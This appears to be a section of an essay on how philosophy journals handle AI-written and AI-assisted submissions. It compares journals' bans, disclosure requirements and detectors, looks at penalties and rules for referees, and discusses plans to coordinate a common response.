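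Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that Goldstein and Brennan both described the publication as an experiment. They seem to have wanted different things from it. Goldstein said he aimed to discover "new, important truths", and he thinks using AI well leads to more of them. Brennan was more concerned with policy. In remarks quoted by Linacre, he called it "a reasonable question" whether journals should require more prominent disclosure, and said readers' arguments might inform the journal's eventual rules.

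One article, accepted by a journal that knew about the AI, is weak evidence that AI can write publishable philosophy, but it did start an argument. Goldstein's post drew more than 340 comments, which Svensson describes as either furious or enthusiastic. Some commenters agreed that philosophy aims at truth and that philosophers should use AI if it helps. Others complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson replies that these problems are not new in philosophy.

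Eleven days after the post, Daily Nous reported the ban. Seth Lazar, an associate editor of the journal, had announced it on X with a short argument. With the premise that connects it to AI filled in, it runs:

1. Journals spread new knowledge, and they also identify and credential talented researchers.
2. There are many other ways to spread knowledge, but few other ways to credential researchers.
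3. An article that an AI wrote is poor evidence of its listed author's talent.
4. So journals shouldn't publish AI-authored articles.

This argument is compatible with Goldstein and Claude having found something true, but it implies that they could have put it in a preprint archive. A critic might reply that a prominent label would protect the credential just as well, since a hiring committee could discount a labelled article. But *Philosophy & Public Affairs* also has limited space and referees, and the editors may prefer to use both for papers that do show what their authors can do.

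The argument also makes enforcement more important. Goldstein told everyone what Claude had done, so nobody need be misled about his abilities, but an author who hides a model's role gets the full credential. If the ban mainly stops people who disclose their AI use, as Goldstein did, it will make the journal's credential less reliable. This section does not establish where the ban draws the line between AI-authored and AI-assisted text.

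### What to forbid

Almost every policy rules out AI as an author, usually because a model can't take responsibility for a paper's content. This rule is the easiest to enforce and the least useful, since Goldstein's article complied with it.

Policies differ much more on smaller uses, such as having ChatGPT polish a sentence or suggest an objection to the paper's thesis. The table compares the two versions of the *Ethics* policy with the policies of the BJPS and the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*.

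| Policy | ChatGPT polishes a sentence | ChatGPT suggests an objection |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics*, draft guidelines | Acknowledge it | Cite ChatGPT and, ideally, the original source |
| *Ethics*, December 2025 | No note needed, on Portmore's reading | Disclose it and look for the original source |
| BJPS, October 2026 | Declare it; strongly discouraged | Declare it; strongly discouraged |
| *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* | Forbidden | Forbidden |

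The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal has the strictest rule. Its *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI made no contribution to the "content, style, or citations" of the manuscript, which would be false if AI had polished even one sentence. An earlier statement by a group of mostly bioethics editors, reported in The Hastings Center's *Journal Editors Issue Guidance on the Use of AI in Scholarly Publishing*, allowed authors to use AI-generated text openly and called a complete ban "too broad" and perhaps "impossible to enforce". Better detectors have since made a ban easier to enforce against papers written entirely by a model, but not against papers in which a model polished a sentence.

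The BJPS uses a sliding scale instead. The more an author relies on AI for arguments, examples, summaries of other people's work or readability, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. They call this approach precautionary because they think it less risky to be too restrictive than too permissive. They also regard philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons", with understanding as its aim. A sliding scale lets editors treat a paragraph polished with AI differently from an argument generated by it, but authors have to guess how much AI use will get a paper rejected.

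The BJPS policy is stricter in tone about using AI to polish English than about using it to translate. Its sample declaration is for a paper that ChatGPT translated from German, so all the English wording came from the model. Yet the policy strongly discourages authors from using AI to make their own English more readable. This could give a German philosopher who writes decent but awkward English a reason to write in German and have AI translate the paper. The Open Library of Humanities is more lenient on both uses, and recognises that some people, including those who dictate because of a disability, may need AI tools.

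We haven't determined the AI policies of *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, the two journals in Noichl's sample. So even if MELD correctly flagged a paper in one of them, we couldn't say whether its author had broken a rule.

### What authors must disclose

According to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore's first guidelines for *Ethics* asked authors to put any text borrowed from an AI in quotation marks. The guidelines also asked them to acknowledge even simple editing by ChatGPT, with the date and web address.

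The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in the comments that nobody expects this for human help. A graduate student thanks an advisor in general terms and doesn't put the advisor's suggested rewordings in quotation marks. Weatherson argued that either students should start using quotation marks or chatbots need special treatment, and he rejected both options. Another commenter, Kimberly, answered that a student has to interpret an advisor's feedback and work it into the paper, whereas a chatbot can supply a large block of finished text. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the duty to disclose should depend on how much the model contributed.

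The official policy moved partly in that direction. As Daily Nous reported in December 2025, it drops the quotation marks but still requires authors to say which tools generated content in the paper and how they used them. Under the policy, an author who gets an objection from ChatGPT should also try to find out who first made it, since the model may be repeating a published argument. The editors add that, other things being equal, a paper may be less publishable if it contains content that didn't originate with the author.

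The policy was difficult to apply. Kenny Easwaran asked about a paper of his in which Claude had written the code for the diagrams on nine pages. Portmore thought the policy called for a note about them, but he had also said that using ChatGPT to edit one's own prose isn't dishonest, even without acknowledgment. An author could therefore have to disclose AI help with a diagram, which no text detector would catch, but not AI edits to a page of their own prose, which a detector might well flag.

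The BJPS avoids this problem by requiring authors to declare all AI use, including AI features in ordinary software. They must put a short statement directly after the abstract, where it is harder to miss than Goldstein's acknowledgments. For anything more complicated than translation, they must also list the tools, the dates and the exact wording of every prompt that produced output. Editors who gave feedback for OLH's *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) thought that declaring every use was unrealistic because AI tools are now so common. Some suggested focusing on whether AI created the research or only assisted with it.

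An author's prompts can be good evidence of understanding, for example if they show the author spending two weeks correcting Claude's misreadings of Kant. But someone who consulted a chatbot daily for a year would have to append hundreds of pages of prompts, and few referees would read them.

### Why authors may not disclose

Michele Loi, in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025), argues that academic publishing requires authors to disclose AI assistance and then penalises them for it. Prestige goes to work that appears to be the author's own, so authors have an incentive to conceal the help. A sliding scale like the BJPS's makes the penalty official and makes it largest for the authors whose disclosures matter most.

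Authors can have a strong incentive to hide their use of AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a paper drafted by a model has a 10% chance of acceptance if its author hides this and a 4% chance if the author discloses it. Hiding it therefore gains the author an expected 0.06 publications. If one such author in 100 is caught, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than six publications to remove the incentive. If screening catches 30 in 100, a penalty equivalent to just over a fifth of a publication is enough. The journal could also reduce the disadvantage of disclosing. If disclosure lowered the chance of acceptance only to 9%, a penalty equivalent to just over one publication would be enough even if only one in 100 were caught.

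Many authors will disclose their use of AI simply because the journal asks. But a policy that relies only on declarations gives authors who are tempted to hide it little reason to disclose.

Nicolas Delon, a philosopher who criticised the *Ethics* policy, raised the same problem in the discussion of Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026). He called the policy "basically an honor system" and worried that editors and referees would think less of any paper with a disclosure. He also suspected that readers who distrust AI would give well-known scholars the benefit of the doubt but not unknown ones. Another commenter, Eli, argued that a stranger's pledge has no credibility, so a system of pledges disadvantages the outsiders that peer review is supposed to admit.

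Eli's point is too strong if pledges have consequences, because an editor has grounds to act later against a stranger who signed a false statement, even if no one believed it at the time. But Delon's worry about unequal suspicion remains. One remedy is for editors to withhold declarations from referees until they submit their reports. The BJPS instead shares them from the start.

Few authors seem to disclose AI use. In the study mentioned earlier, about 0.1% of 75,000 papers disclosed it. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) reports that the study appeared in PNAS and covered papers published since 2023. If 5% of the papers were AI-assisted, a low guess for recent science, about one in 50 of those disclosed it. Not all the others broke a rule, because many journals don't require authors to mention polishing. A journal that used its authors' declarations to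 measure AI use would greatly underestimate it.

### Screening submissions

Editors hardly need a detector for some of the submissions they now receive. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes Udo Schuklenk, who wrote that *Bioethics* had received a double-digit number of papers with strong evidence of machine-generated content. Little in them made sense, and the authors often gave false university affiliations. Schuklenk suspected somebody was testing the journal's defences.

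Weak papers take more of an editor's time when they are well written. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal and teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen", so they sound better, but the underlying argument "isn't quite there". An editor can reject an obvious fake in a minute but may have to read half of a polished paper before noticing that it has no argument.

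The number of submissions can grow quickly. *The New Atlantis*, a journal about science and technology, received fewer than 10 unsolicited submissions a month before ChatGPT and 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). At half an hour each, reading them would take about 41 hours a month instead of less than five. AI may not account for the whole increase, but the editors have to read the submissions whatever the cause.

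The easiest useful check is on references. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an August 2025 article by Alexis Demas over invented references. The article argued against the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits performance-enhancing drugs. Ognjen Arandjelović published a critique of it in *Bioethics* in March 2026, and Gibson (2026) describes the critique in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*. Besides the invented citations, Arandjelović found references that didn't support Demas's claims. He stressed that apparently no referee, editor or reader had noticed.

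In an editorial in the same issue as the critique, Schuklenk wrote that this couldn't have happened at *Bioethics*. Wiley gives its editors an automated reference check, which he said would have eliminated the paper before peer review. That is plausible for the invented citations but less so for the other references, because a program that only confirms that a source exists won't detect that a paper misrepresents it. Someone still has to look up a few of the citations that matter most to the argument.

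The next step could be to use a detector, but journals' own rules can prevent this. The BJPS has one of the strictest AI policies in philosophy, but its editors can't use Pangram to enforce it because the journal bans sharing manuscripts with AI. The ban is meant to protect confidentiality, which Knoks and colleagues were already worried about in 2024 because detection companies might train AI on the papers they check.

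The simplest solution is to ask authors, perhaps on the submission form, to agree to one scan by a named service that keeps no copy and doesn't train on the text. Authors who refuse could instead let the editors run an open-source detector on the journal's own computer, though the editors would need to be more careful about false positives. Either way, a flag should only prompt an editor to look more closely, for the reasons given earlier about judging single papers.

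### What to do about breaches

Penalties vary about as much as the rules. The *Ethics* policy allows editors to ban offenders from submitting or refereeing. The *BJPS* may retract a paper whose author failed to declare AI use, and the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* reserves the right to retract publicly. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, made undisclosed AI use a ground for retraction in August 2025, according to Blake.

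Retraction seems excessive for an author who forgot to mention that ChatGPT had fixed some grammatical articles and verb endings. Publishing a correction that adds the missing disclosure would be enough to inform readers. Retraction makes more sense if the author denied using a model that wrote most of the paper, or if the paper cites works that don't exist.

Editors also have to decide who has the burden of proof. Polar Research, a journal outside philosophy, permanently rejects a paper with AI-invented references unless its authors can show that the references are real, according to its guidance page *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*. This is fair, because anyone who has read a real article can produce a copy within minutes. According to Entangled Text, *The New Atlantis* will presume that text that reads like AI was written by AI unless the writer proves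 otherwise. Proving who wrote a text is far harder, particularly for someone who kept no drafts. A magazine can turn down an essay for any reason, so the rule may do limited harm there, but a journal whose decisions affect who gets tenure should be more careful.

The BJPS applies its policy only to new submissions, though the editors may act on an earlier paper if they judge that its author's use of AI was misconduct. Some journals have backlogs of a year or more, so papers submitted under old rules will keep appearing long after new ones take effect. If journals printed each paper's submission date and the version of the policy that applied to it, they would prevent some unfair accusations.

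### What referees may do

A philosophy PhD student in the United States told Daily Nous that the more detailed and positive of two referee reports on a paper now seems to have come from a chatbot (*Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*). The student was frustrated at having waited months for feedback that anyone could get from a chatbot immediately.

Publishers broadly agree that referees may not upload manuscripts to AI tools, but they disagree about whether referees may use AI to polish their reports. In April 2026 Elsevier prohibited this, while Taylor & Francis allowed it. By August Elsevier allowed referees to use AI to improve the language and structure of reports they had written themselves (Panda 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). Portmore would let a referee for *Ethics* soften a harsh report with AI. The BJPS strongly discourages this, partly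 because editors learn something from a report's tone.

*Ethics* bars uploading to services that lack adequate access controls, a less strict rule than the one in Portmore's draft. A commenter asked about a university contract that forbids OpenAI to see or train on what staff upload. Portmore replied that this might be enough for now, but that the referee was responsible for making sure.

AI-written referee reports may be better than human ones, which would make a ban on AI reports harder to defend. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Earlier comparisons were mixed. In one, human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more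 detailed and varied points than AI reports did. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. None of these results shows how well AI referees philosophy papers.

The quality of an AI review does not excuse a referee who submits it in secret, because the editor asked for the referee's own judgment and could have got an AI review without waiting. Journals that want AI reviews can commission and label them, as the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence did when it added one to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

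There is a better case for letting referees use AI privately to double-check their work, but Weatherson compared this to letting safe drivers ignore the speed limit in the discussion on Daily Nous. AI might improve some reviews, but allowing it could lower the average quality if too many referees went from checking their work with AI to having AI do it for them.

### A common response, and how to check the rules

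The Marc Sanders Foundation, which funds work in philosophy, hopes that the profession will coordinate its response. Weinberg announced a conference that the foundation is paying for, to be held at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027. The editors-in-chief of nine journals, including *Ethics*, *Ergo*, *Mind* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, have confirmed that they will attend. Representatives of the American Philosophical Association and several academic presses will also attend, along with experts on copyright law.

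Commenters were sceptical. One thought philosophers were more likely to agree about free will. Easwaran doubted that coordination across such a large and diverse community was possible or desirable, but liked the idea of smaller communities working out different responses that don't undercut one another. Matthew Hammerton suggested the post should have referred to the *US* profession. The BJPS, whose policy is among the most detailed in the field, was not on the list of confirmed journals.

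Publishers already coordinate some of the rules. The *American Journal of Political Science*, another Wiley journal, says in its *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026) that its policy must conform to Wiley's, partly because of legal concerns such as copyright. The same presumably goes for *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, so its editors couldn't list Claude as an author even if the philosophers at the conference wanted them to. According to Blake, more than 100 university presses also signed a charter in November 2026 that commits them to keeping human judgment central, but this commitment is too general to help an editor decide how to handle a paragraph polished by AI.

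Easwaran's plurality seems the better aim for rules about what is acceptable, because philosophers disagree about what journals are for. A common disclosure form would be easier to agree on. It could have separate questions about polishing, translation, drafting and arguments, and authors could reuse it when they submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Journals could also share methods of checking, since some kinds of rules are much easier to check than others.

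| Rule | Practical check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't be an author | Read the byline | AI-written papers under a human name |
| No AI-written text | Run a detector with the author's consent, then question the author | Drafts that the author edited heavily |
| No AI polishing | None that works well | Most polishing |
| No AI-supplied arguments | Ask the author to explain choices in the paper | Authors who have mastered the model's argument |
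| Declare all AI use | Compare declarations with detector results | Uses that leave no trace in the wording |
| No invented references | Search for each one, then ask the author for a copy | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Referees write their own reports | Run a detector on the reports | AI judgments that a referee has reworded |

A rule against using AI to polish prose or supply arguments may still be worth having, because conscientious authors will follow it. But editors should expect it to affect mainly those authors, and should be slow to set severe penalties for violations they can rarely prove.

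Editors can also test a disclosure rule without accusing anybody. Suppose a journal requires authors to declare all AI use, and five of its 200 accepted papers carry a declaration. A detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate flags 24 of the 200, or 12%. The correction formula gives (12 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 12.4%, roughly 25 papers. About 20 authors therefore used AI without declaring it. The editors would know that the rule was failing, though not which authors had broken it. The nine journals due in New York could each contribute 100 recent articles to a joint audit like this, with the authors' consent and without publishing names.
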